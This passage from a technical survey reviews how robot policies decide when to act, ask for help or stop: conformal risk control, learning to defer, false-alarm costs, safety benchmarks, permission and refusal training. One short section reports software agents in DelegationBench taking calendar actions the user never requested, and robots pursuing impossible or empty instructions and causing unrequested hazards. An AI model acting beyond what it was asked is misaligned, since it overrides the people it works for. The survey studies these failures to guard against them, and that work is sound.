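*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a milder version that applies the same idea to the average loss instead of to each case. This version allows a threshold only if all stricter thresholds also meet the target. With a 15% target, it would reject the seven-episode threshold from the earlier example, because accepting only four episodes gives a risk of 25%, and it would choose three episodes instead. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, this version's guarantee holds only as the amount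 of data grows without limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method avoids the difficulty by calculating its bound from the accepted cases alone, but it is stricter. If the gate accepted 300 of 375 calibration decisions, the method would certify a violation rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence only if there were five or fewer violations among the 300 (1.7%). BOKBO's rate of 3.1% would be too high.

Some of the BOKBO paper's other claims are also stronger than its tables support. It reports that BOKBO recovers 87% of the safety improvement that perfect knowledge would give, but the fall in violations from 8.6% to 3.1% is 64% of the possible improvement. It also reports that a looser target of 10% cuts violations by an order of magnitude, but the table shows a median of 6.1%, a reduction of less than a third.

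### Averages across tasks and calibration sets

A limit on the overall violation rate can hide large differences between tasks. In BOKBO's tests, the share of candidate actions that caused a violation ranged from zero for cream cheese to 16% for tomato sauce. With one threshold for all tasks, the violation rate for ketchup stayed at or below 5% on only 71% of splits. With a separate threshold for each task, the rate stayed at or below 5% on at least 93% of splits for every task, but coverage fell from 80% to 74%.

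Setting a separate threshold for each task also splits the calibration data, leaving about 38 decisions per task. One executed violation would be 2.6% of these, and the formula allows only 2.4%, so no threshold could allow even one. By the rule of three, 38 decisions without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 8%. The limit can still hold on average across many calibration sets, but the data provide little evidence about any one task.

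Singh and colleagues also simulated ten single deployments, each with one trained predictor and one threshold. The median violation rate was 3.1%, but the rates ranged from 1.2% to 7.1%. An operator could not have known in advance where in that range their robot would fall.

The bound also applies to one decision at a time. If a task requires 20 decisions, and each executed action has an independent 5% chance of a violation, 64% of completed tasks will include at least one violation. To limit violations per task, an engineer would have to treat each whole task as a single calibration case, which requires many more episodes.

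### When new cases do not resemble the old ones

All the conformal guarantees here assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy this assumption. Consecutive steps of one episode aren't exchangeable because each scene develops from the last, so 200 steps from one episode can't be counted as 200 calibration cases.

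Distribution shift breaks the assumption directly. Singh and colleagues set a threshold using candidates with noise levels up to 0.20, then tested it at 0.25. The median violation rate rose from 2.7% to 8.7%, and the bound held on 34% of splits. Coverage also rose, from 78% to 84%, so the gate stopped fewer actions just as they became more dangerous, which would have looked like an improvement to an operator who watched only the number of stops.

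The median violation rate stayed between 3.8% and 4.4% under three smaller changes, including a move from one LIBERO suite to another. It was higher on new tasks. When the predictor was trained on seven tasks and tested on the other three, the median rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. The paper counts the first two as meeting the 5% limit, but all three exceed it. Violations also often exceeded the limit when the policy changed. A predictor trained on OpenVLA-OFT and applied to π0-FAST kept them within the limit on only 42% of splits.

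A gate can break exchangeability even if the room, the tasks and the policy stay the same. Engineers usually collect calibration episodes without a gate, and adding one changes which situations the robot meets next. Suppose the gate pauses the robot with a cup half lifted, a person puts the cup back in a slightly different place, and the robot resumes. No calibration episode continues from such a position, so the old threshold has no guarantee there.

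Whether this matters depends on what happens after a stop. The limit on false stops for whole episodes still applies if an alarm ends the attempt, because a gated episode is then identical to an ungated one until the alarm sounds. If the robot resumes or tries again, the limit no longer applies.

Retrying is especially dangerous because it gives the gate more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that every available action in a scene is unsafe, and that the gate has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting each proposed action. If the robot keeps generating new actions until one passes, and the errors are independent, the gate has a 65% chance of accepting an unsafe action within ten tries. The calibration data covered only one try per scene, so the guarantee doesn't extend to retries.

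Engineers can reduce the problem by collecting calibration episodes with the gate and its fallback running, and by counting a sequence of retries as one decision. If they then change the threshold, the robot will again meet different situations, so they will need new episodes to check the limit.

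## Handing the decision to a person or another controller

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to abstaining, whatever happens afterwards. When a robot hands over to a person or another controller, though, the loss depends on how well that person or controller can handle the situation.

### Comparing the robot with its helper

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, in which a model either decides a case itself or passes it to an outside decision-maker. Training minimises the loss of the two together:

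total loss = Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) · (model's loss on case i) + sᵢ · (helper's loss on case i)]

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model passes case i on and 0 if it decides the case itself. If the helper's loss is the same in every case, this is ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on tumours without pigment. Under a fixed penalty, the model would pass these tumours to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

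Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on the case at hand. They also allow for a cost of asking. Suppose that a robot would succeed with probability p and its helper with probability q, that a failure costs L, and that asking costs c. Handing over is cheaper when (1 − q)L + c < (1 − p)L, which means

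q − p > c/L

A robot with a 0.7 chance of success should keep control if its helper's chance is 0.6. A robot with a 0.90 chance should hand over to a helper with a 0.99 chance, unless asking costs more than 9% of what a failure costs. A gate with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would do the opposite in both cases. Even perfectly calibrated success confidence therefore can't settle the matter, because it contains no information about the helper. (If failures are costly enough, neither the robot nor the helper should try, and the robot should stop.)

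Mozannar and Sontag train one network to make both decisions by adding a "defer" output to a classifier. The loss for one training case is

loss = −log(probability of the correct answer) − m · log(probability of deferring)

where m is 1 if the expert got this case right and 0 if not. With enough data and a flexible enough network, an answer that is right with probability p receives an output of p/(1 + q), and deferring receives q/(1 + q). For 0.7 against 0.6, these are 0.44 and 0.38, so the network answers. The comparison is correct, but anyone who read the 0.44 as the network's confidence would be misled.

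Mozannar and Sontag show that estimating p and q with separate models and then comparing them can fail when the classifier is limited. In their example, the classifier can only draw a straight line between two classes, and the data contain a large group that the expert classifies perfectly and a smaller group that a straight line could separate. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither, while one trained together with the deferral rule can leave the large group to the expert and fit the small one. Their own loss does not remove the problem entirely. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that later versions for several experts are not "realizable consistent", even with one expert, so training may miss a perfect division of labour that the network could represent.

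These methods need records of how the helper performs. For a robot, those records are episodes in which the helper took over from similar positions, and they are rare. Madras and colleagues used simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to obtain. The robot systems below estimate whether the robot needs help, and mostly assume that the helper will succeed.

### Asking which plan the person wants

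*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that use a language model to plan. The language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. KnowNo scores each option by the token probability of its answer letter, so the scores measure confidence in a plan, not in a movement.

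The robot keeps each option whose score reaches a conformal threshold, set from 400 labelled scenarios. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two on the counter. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot asks which to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.80 and the metal one falls below 0.25, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest score in each sequence so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

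The tests of KnowNo used an arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%, and a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

| Trial | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
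| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

Asking greatly increased success, but the robot asked in most trials, partly because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. In the sorting task, for example, the language model received only some of the person's preferences.

In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target but the completed tasks did not, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can execute any plan it chooses and that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asked for help in 67% of trials and people answered wrongly 5% of the time, the success rate could fall by about three more percentage points.

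Ren and colleagues also repeated the kitchen planning with GPT-3.5, whose answers were biased towards options D and E. The model still produced correct plans in 87% of scenarios, but needed help in 86% of them. With this kind of calibration, a poor confidence score mainly takes up more of the person's time.

### Asking when no available movement would work

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can execute any plan. Their robot samples ten possible movement sequences from a diffusion policy. A world model, which is a network that predicts future camera images, estimates what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results in words. A second vision-language model, the verifier, then assigns probabilities to the descriptions and to "none of the above". Conformal calibration again determines which options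 remain, with three possible results:

- If one movement remains, the robot executes it.
- If several options remain, it asks the person a question in words.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls, and later trains a small correction network on the recording.

The score this system trusts is the verifier's. Yuan and colleagues found that vision-language models are overconfident in this role. Suppose that someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. The verifier tends to pick one of them, although the person may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list possible meanings of the instruction and their probabilities, then judge the options under each meaning, and average:

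P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) · P(meaning | instruction)

If the verifier gives a 10% chance that the person is left-handed, "none of the above" now receives a probability of about 0.1.

The table shows success rates on a physical arm, with 20 trials for each figure.

| System | Cup, clear request | Cup, ambiguous request | Block, clear request | Block, ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
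| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Uncalibrated verifier | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Calibrated verifier that can ask questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| The same after training on corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

Most of the improvement on clear requests came from having a verifier. The ability to ask helped mainly with ambiguous requests, although a difference of 15 percentage points is only three trials.

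Yuan and colleagues also compared how much human effort different triggers required. EnsembleDAgger, which calls for help when several copies of the policy disagree, had a person in control for 16% of the time on the cup task and 26% on the block task, compared with 6% and 5% for the new system. This is evidence against using low-level disagreement as the trigger. However, the comparison understates the effort the new system requires, because it counts answering a question as a single time step, when a person takes several seconds to read and answer one. The conformal guarantee assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions of them are always right.

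### Requests based on token uncertainty

*INSIGHT* relies most directly on the policy's own confidence. For every action token that π0-FAST produces, it records the entropy, the negative log probability, and two other uncertainty measures calculated from the logits. A small network takes the whole sequence of measures as input and estimates whether the robot needs help at that step. One version of the network was trained on an expert's judgments of whether each step's action contributed to the task, and another only on whether each episode succeeded.

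On a physical arm in a toy kitchen, the version with step labels requested help at 78% of the steps that needed it, and 80% of its requests were justified. A single conformal threshold on entropy flagged slightly more of these steps, 82%, but only 32% of its requests were justified. It kept missed steps within its 20% limit by also flagging many steps that needed no help. As in the work of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, token probabilities were much more useful when a trained network took them as input.

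This ability weakened when the researchers moved objects or introduced new ones. The version with step labels then caught only 43% of the steps that needed help. *INSIGHT* acknowledges that the labels are subjective, and it does not report whether answering the requests would have made the robot succeed more often.

### Stopping before an unfamiliar task

*Act, Think or Abstain* decides once, before the robot moves. Its score measures how far the current scene and instruction are from those of familiar tasks, using representations from the policy's vision-language backbone. When it abstains, the robot halts without asking anyone for help.

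In simulation, 641 of the gate's 682 abstentions prevented a failure. Without the gate, the two policies in the test failed in 56% of the 1,440 episodes, so abstaining at random would also have prevented a failure more than half the time. A better measure is the failure rate in the 758 episodes the robot attempted with the gate, which was about 7%. Many of the decisions were easy, since SmolVLA succeeded in only two of the 240 episodes with moved objects or altered tasks. The gate stopped 236 of those 240.

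On a physical arm, 34 of 40 abstentions prevented a failure, and the gate stopped none of the 30 attempts at familiar tasks. The check delayed the first movement by about half a second in simulation, or 1.6 seconds when the system revised the prompt. The check runs only once, so it cannot detect if the robot drops something later.

### Temporary help from a stronger controller

The *VLAConf* study tested whether its success confidence could determine when a robot should hand over control. π0.5 attempted 300 episodes of LIBERO-Goal. When the estimated risk was high enough, an expert controller took over for up to four action chunks, then returned control to π0.5.

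| Episodes with help | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88.7% |
| 10%, chosen by VLAConf | 94.7% |
| 20%, chosen by VLAConf | 94.3% |
| 30%, chosen by VLAConf | 92.0% |
| 9%, chosen at random | 89.7% |
| 9%, chosen by elapsed time | 91.0% |
| All | 92.3% |
| Expert in control throughout | 97.7% |

Handing over 30 of the 300 episodes produced 18 more successes, a much larger gain per handover than random help gave. But the researchers chose those 30 retrospectively, by ranking the complete recordings of all 300 by their highest risk score, without using the outcomes. A robot in use would have to rely on a threshold set from earlier episodes, and could ask for help more or less often than intended.

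More help did not increase success, which fell from 94.7% to 92.0%, although the confidence intervals overlap and the decline may be chance. Even with help in every episode, success was clearly well below the expert's own 97.7%. One possible reason is that a brief handover can leave the robot in a position from which π0.5 is less likely to succeed. The q in the deferral rule therefore has to be the success rate of the actual handover, including what happens after the robot regains control. When elapsed time triggered the handover, help in 27% of episodes gave 94.0% success, so the advantage of *VLAConf* over a simple clock was also limited to small amounts of help.

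### Which interventions can still succeed

An alarm is useful only if something can still be done. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured whether this was the case by replaying the same moment with different responses. They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Plus, which alters features such as camera position and lighting. Of the 1,562 episodes, 262 failed. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy after each chunk of actions, then restored 10,083 of these states and ran 128,340 continuations from them.

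In each continuation, the policy either carried on immediately or resumed after a fixed script in which the robot froze, lowered and released any object it was holding, and drew back. Both kinds of continuation had to finish within the original limit of 220 steps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from that state is at least 50%.

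OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 episodes on LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 of these contained a state from which the policy could have recovered by carrying on, but 34 contained a recoverable state if the robot could either carry on or switch to a script. The last recoverable state typically came at step 44 for carrying on and step 64 for the script. In the other 32 failures, neither response had a good chance of success at any point the researchers tested, so even with a perfect alarm, the robot would have needed a different fallback.

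The script was not always better. With π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with the script, the same number as when the policy carried on. With a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers weakened by adding random errors to its movements, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable if the policy carried on and 41 with the script. Whether it is too late to help therefore depends on the available fallback as well as the robot's situation, so a gate's designer needs to know what the alarm will trigger before choosing when it should go off.

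### How many false alarms a reset can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it pays to stop the robot at an alarm, reset the scene and start again. They measure all costs in resets, so one reset costs 1, and they price execution time so that a typical successful episode costs 0.1. A robot that never stops early still needs a reset after each failure. Stopping at alarms breaks even with never intervening when the false-alarm rate among successful episodes is

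f* = p / (1 − p) · d · c(T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never)

Δ = 1 + c(t_fa − T_s)

The terms are as follows:

- p / (1 − p) is the number of failures per success, where p is the failure rate.
- d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm.
- c(T_f − t_d) is the execution cost saved by stopping a failure early. c is the cost of one step, T_f is when failed episodes end, and t_d is when the alarm sounds in them.
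- Δ is the immediate cost of a false alarm: one reset, less the execution time that the interrupted episode would still have used. t_fa is the average time of a false alarm, and T_s is when those episodes would have succeeded.
- C_never is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start, which the robot has to pay again after a false alarm.

The paper works through a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has made little progress for some time.

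| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, p | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures detected, d | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| End of failed episodes, T_f | step 220 | step 220 |
| Alarm in failed episodes, t_d | step 133.0 | step 129.3 |
| False alarm, t_fa | step 61.9 | step 62.7 |
| Natural end of those episodes, T_s | step 116.0 | step 128.9 |
| Cost per step, c | 0.1 / 97 | 0.1 / 112 |
| Cost from a fresh start, C_never | 0.297 | 0.255 |
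| Break-even false-alarm rate, f* | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, stopping a failure at step 133 saves 87 steps, which are worth 0.090 resets. A false alarm costs 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.241 resets, about 14 times as much. There are 0.159 failures for every success, so

f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241 ≈ 0.010

The monitor's threshold was meant to produce a 5% false alarm rate, but the rate on new episodes was 7.25%. Resets per completed task were then 0.0835 higher than with no monitor, an increase of 28%.

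Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would not allow many more false alarms. It would save 220 steps per failure, equivalent to 0.23 resets for OpenVLA-OFT. These savings would outweigh the false alarms if those occurred in at most 2.8% to 3.3% of successful episodes, or 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5, depending on when they occurred. The limit is low because a failed episode needs a reset whether or not anyone stops it early, so stopping early saves only time. The limit also falls as policies improve. If the failure rate were 3% and steps and resets were weighted the same way, it would be only about 0.6%, even with perfect detection.

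None of the monitors tested was shown to improve on never intervening on the two main sets of episodes. The closest was disagreement between π0.5's sampled actions, a raw confidence score, which had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and added 0.0235 resets per task. A detector modelled on SAFE ranked failures well, but its threshold transferred badly. It was set for 5% false alarms and produced 26.5%, which added about 0.5 resets per task. Using the recovery script instead of a reset made the added burden 3 to 13 times smaller, but still gave no clear benefit.

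The result was different for weaker policies. On the versions of OpenVLA-OFT with added movement errors, the SAFE-style detector reduced costs in three of six tests. The largest reduction, 0.043 resets per task, came in a test where 34% of episodes failed.

Standard measures of detection and timing, such as AUROC, favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the monitors did not beat never intervening in any of the 15 cost comparisons. Episode length explains part of the gap. Every failure ran to the 220-step limit, so counting the elapsed chunks was enough to give an AUROC of 1.0. When the researchers looked only at the early part of each episode, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

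### When failures cause damage

All 262 failures in these experiments were timeouts in a simulator, and the cost model counts them as lost time. A physical robot can also break things, so stopping it in time could prevent damage as well as save a few seconds of execution.

Suppose that every failure that runs its course causes damage worth D resets, and that a share s of the alarms in failed episodes come early enough to prevent it. The saving per detected failure becomes c(T_f − t_d) + sD. C_never also rises, by D · p / (1 − p), because each fresh attempt carries a risk of damage. With the other values for OpenVLA-OFT unchanged, the break-even false-alarm rates are:

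| Damage per failure | Every alarm in time | Half in time | None in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 reset | 10.9% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 resets | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |

If the progress monitor's alarms always came in time, acting on them would be worthwhile at its actual rate of 7.25% once the damage per failure exceeded about 0.6 resets. The case against acting on alarms therefore holds when failures do little damage, as when a warehouse robot fumbles a soft parcel, but not when a robot handles glass or works beside people and the alarm comes before the harm. If alarms come too late, severe damage makes stopping less attractive, because each false alarm leads to another attempt that may cause damage.

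### The attention of the person who answers

Calling a person can take much less effort than a reset, since the person can let the robot carry on after a false alarm. Suppose checking an alarm takes a tenth of the effort of a reset, and the person rescues half of the real failures. Each rescue saves a reset and a new attempt, which together equal about 1.3 resets for OpenVLA-OFT. Calling a person would then save more effort than it takes at any false-alarm rate below about 77%, even without counting any saved execution time.

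This assumes that people respond promptly and pay the same attention to every alarm. None of these robot studies reports how long people took to respond, or whether they became less careful as requests accumulated. Alarm fatigue, in which people start to ignore a warning that is usually false, is a plausible risk. At the rates Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured, about a third of the progress monitor's alarms would be false for OpenVLA-OFT and about half for π0.5. If the policy failed in only 3% of episodes and the monitor kept the detection and false-alarm rates it had with OpenVLA-OFT, nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false.

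The number of interruptions can also be high. In *INSIGHT*, the version trained on step labels averaged 0.71 requests per successful episode. Someone supervising ten robots that each complete 20 episodes an hour would receive about 140 unnecessary requests an hour, or one every 25 seconds. The version trained on outcomes averaged 0.12 requests per successful episode, or about 24 an hour for the same person, but it caught 19% of the steps that needed help.

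Response time matters most when the robot can't safely wait. LIBERO runs at about 20 steps per second, so the last recoverable state in OpenVLA-OFT's failures typically came two to three seconds after the start. A person who has to look at a screen and understand the scene would often be too late, unless the robot can pause safely.

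## Safety, permission and hostile inputs

Even a perfect forecast of success would not show whether a robot will cause harm while completing its task, or whether it has permission to do the task. This is because success confidence is trained on a label that records only whether the robot reached the goal.

### Tasks that succeed unsafely

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what robots did on the way to the goal in LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, an expanded version of the RoboCasa kitchen tasks. It checked each episode against up to eight limits. For example, the robot should not press on anything with more than 200 newtons, push a bystander object more than 5 mm, or tilt a carried object more than 15 degrees. An episode counted as unsafe if it broke any limit that applied to its task. The tilt limit does not apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack.

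A confidence score that predicted success perfectly would allow a gate to block every episode that would fail. The last column, calculated from the study's results, shows how many of the remaining episodes would still be unsafe.

| Policy and benchmark | Success rate | Unsafe, all episodes | Unsafe, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 69.4% | 22.6% | 15.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.6% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
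| π0.5, RoboCasa-365 | 42.3% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 49.9% | 46.0% |

The perfect gate would help OpenVLA somewhat, because many of its unsafe episodes are also failures. It would make almost no difference to π0.5 on LIBERO.

The exact rates depend on where the limits are set, and some limits may be too strict. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the limit. Simulated contact forces can also be inaccurate. But a small trial on a physical arm found 4 unsafe episodes among 26 successes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which uses a different set of simulated hazards, also classed between 12.5% and 37.5% of successes as unsafe across four policies.

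Developers can address part of this by collecting safety labels as well as success labels, as BOKBO does for excessive force. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on 607 pairs of successful episodes, one safe and one unsafe in each pair. On LIBERO-Spatial, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The model could not have learned this preference from success labels, because both episodes in each pair were successful.

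Some violations would still be hard for a runtime gate to prevent. Excessive force on LIBERO typically lasted a single control step, with little build-up, so a gate triggered by rising force would usually act too late.

### Permission and identical observations

Suppose a care robot hears "open the medicine cabinet" from someone outside the camera's view. A speech recogniser turns the words into text, which the policy receives along with camera images and joint readings. The policy's input is the same whether the speaker is a nurse, who is allowed to open the cabinet, or a visiting child, who is not.

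Let x_A be everything the policy has received in the permitted situation and x_B everything it has received in the forbidden one. For any score f,

if x_A = x_B, then f(x_A) = f(x_B)

So every threshold treats the two situations alike, whether it is applied to token probabilities, the output of hidden-state detectors or perfectly calibrated success confidence. More training data would not change this. If nurses make 90% of these requests, a robot that always opens the cabinet is wrong in 10% of cases, and one that always refuses is wrong in 90%. Choosing at random gives an error rate between the two.

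The remedy is to add information, for example by identifying the speaker or checking a list of authorised staff. The argument also applies to an external safety check that receives only the policy's inputs. It does not apply when the inputs differ, because a policy could then in principle learn the distinction.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of tasks that need similar movements but differ in whether the robot should do them, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The instructions within each pair differ, so the policy has some basis for telling the tasks apart. After training only on harmless tasks, π0 had learned the movements but not when they were unacceptable. On a physical Franka arm, it completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. In tests of handing objects to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin,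 the rates were 89% and 82%.

Permission can also depend on what a person asked for, even when the action is harmless and every fact is known. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave software agents the same proposed calendar change after two instructions, one to move a meeting and one only to review the calendar for conflicts. Across 12 such pairs, every model chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not requested the action. The models could recognise the difference when asked to judge an action. But when they had to carry out tasks themselves, all ten were less likely to stop and ask, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The study did not test robots, but the result is a reason to test what a system does as well as what it says it would do.

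### Impossible and empty instructions

An instruction can also be impossible to carry out, for example because it names an object that is not there. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether VLAs hold still in such cases and found that they mostly do not.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi et al., 2026) tested six trained models on LIBERO-Goal, with 200 starting arrangements for each condition. Given an empty instruction, all six moved the arm in every episode, and five completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The paper also tested two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither version ever held still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

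The likely cause is the training data. Demonstrations show people doing tasks, and some developers delete the moments when the robot is still. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own policy, which grasped unrelated objects when the instruction did not match the scene.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLAs on 1,413 instructions that contradicted themselves, named absent objects, described the scene wrongly or required something physically impossible. OpenVLA still completed the original LIBERO task in 22.5% of episodes, and π0.5 in up to 77.2%.

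A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would record a refusal and a failed attempt in the same way, so OpenVLA's lower figure does not mean that it refused more often. Hou and colleagues compared failures on invalid instructions with runs in which the same model had succeeded with a valid instruction from the same starting position. The average similarity of the first 20 movements was between 0.65 and 0.85 for all eight models, on a scale where 1 means identical paths. Many of the robots had set off towards the usual object and failed later.

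Such attempts can be harmful even when the request is innocent. Darwish and colleagues found that in 13 of 87 episodes with newly generated instructions, OpenVLA created hazards that nobody had requested, including tipped wine bottles and a stove left on.

These completion rates don't measure the policies' confidence, and a policy's outputs may still contain a useful warning. Jang and colleagues compared the first movements a policy planned for the given instruction with those it planned for an empty instruction. If the two were nearly the same, their gate held the arm still. For five of the six models, the gate stopped at least 96% of episodes with empty or meaningless instructions and no more than 5% of those with real ones. For the sixth, π0.5, it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of episodes with the instruction "xxx". The score measures whether the instruction changes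 the movement, and an impossible request can change it too, so such a request could pass the gate. The scores in the earlier tests of distance from the training data did detect instructions that named missing objects.

### Training a robot to refuse

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to act, but this works poorly for VLAs. Jang and colleagues put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction, but none of the six models stayed still. When Hou and colleagues told π0-FAST to check the instruction first, its completion rate on invalid tasks fell by 20.8 percentage points, but its success rate on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points.

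Prompting works better for the vision-language models that plan a robot's steps in words. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* by Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on only 16.5% of 6,069 instructions that it should not have followed. The best prompting method raised this to 93.6%. Because none of these instructions was valid, the rate does not measure how often the model would refuse valid ones.

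Other researchers add refusals to the training data. In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model one token for starting a movement and another for rejecting the instruction, so it could assign probability to not acting. They made many of the training examples by changing words in existing instructions, such as "blue block" to "orange block" when there was no orange block. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to point out a false premise and suggest an alternative. They report that detection accuracy improved by 58.89% over their baselines, with no loss on feasible tasks.

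The training examples determine what the policy learns to refuse. In three training runs, Jang and colleagues replaced about 15% of the instructions with empty, vague or random text, paired with a command to hold still. The three models completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes with such inputs, although the arm often drifted. They had learned to recognise text that does not look like a task, but they had not learned to recognise impossible tasks. When the instruction named an absent object, they started every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes.

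Refusal training was more successful in the *HazardArena* tests. When the researchers added equal numbers of refusal examples, π0's completion of hazardous tasks on the physical arm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, with no loss on harmless tasks. In simulation it fell from 33% to 4%, and the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and unsafe tasks looked very similar. The training covered the hazards used in the test, so the results are weaker evidence of how π0 would handle new ones.

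The same study tested a separate vision-language model as a judge. The model flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the cases involving property damage or loss. It also wrongly flagged a third of the safe cases in the fire category. A second model can therefore help identify hazards, but it can also miss whole categories of them.

A robot may also be unable to tell from a single view whether an object is absent. A red cup it cannot see may be behind the kettle. *VLN-NF* (2026), a study of robot navigation, found that adding a "not found" option could make a robot give up too early. In *SafeVantage*, Lewis, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot choose new viewpoints before deciding whether a type of object was in a house. After eight moves it gave a definite answer in 58% of cases, compared with 38% for the main alternative. Its combined penalty for errors,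 abstentions and travel was also slightly lower. When there is doubt, a gate should sometimes have the robot gather more information instead of stopping it.

### Authorisation as a set of separate checks

Or proposes that a system outside the policy should authorise each action. The proposal is a position, not evidence that such a system works. The table applies its seven checks to a robot in a warehouse aisle.

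| Check | Question for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Does the movement fit an acceptable request? |
| World state | Are the map and sensor readings reliable? |
| Physical feasibility | Can the robot stop before it hits something? |
| Site rules | May it enter this aisle? |
| Timing | Will the movement stay safe over the next few seconds? |
| Fallback | What will the robot do if it cannot proceed? |
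| Record | Could an investigator reconstruct the decision? |

The robot may act only if the action passes every check, so a high score on one check cannot make up for failing another. Policy confidence could be used as evidence, but it would not be enough on its own to permit the movement.

In Or's main example, a robot is told to drive to a pallet, and its policy proposes a speed of 1.2 metres per second. The distance it needs to stop is

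d = vτ + v² / (2a) + m

Here v is the speed, τ is the delay before braking starts (0.25 seconds), a is the braking deceleration (1.6 m/s²), and m is a safety margin (0.2 metres). The robot travels 0.30 metres before it begins to brake and 0.45 metres while braking. With the margin, it needs 0.95 metres.

Because of an obstruction, the robot can rely on only 0.80 metres of clear space, so it must not proceed at that speed. Policy confidence does not appear in the formula, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.999 would not shorten the stopping distance. The robot could instead slow to 1.0 metre per second, at which it would need only 0.76 metres to stop, and check again as it moves.

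The calculation can permit an unsafe movement if its inputs are wrong. If an old map shows two metres of free space, the formula permits the movement and the robot may hit the pallet. If the floor is wet and braking is half as strong, the robot needs 1.40 metres instead of 0.95. To guard against such errors, Or suggests assuming the worst state consistent with the sensors' uncertainty, but someone still has to estimate that uncertainty correctly.

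Someone also has to write the rules in advance, in terms the system can measure. This is easy for stopping distance but hard for a rule like "do not throw away anything valuable". Judging value may require another learned model, with errors like those of the judge in *HazardArena*.

False stops add up across checks as well as across steps. If each of the seven checks wrongly blocked 1% of acceptable actions, and their errors were independent, together they would block 6.8% of acceptable actions. Only about a fifth of episodes with 22 decisions would then finish without an interruption.

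### Hostile inputs

The failures described so far can happen without an attacker. Someone who deliberately alters a scene or an instruction may also be able to make a policy choose a wrong action with high confidence. Raw confidence offers little protection, because the network computes it from the same altered inputs as the action.

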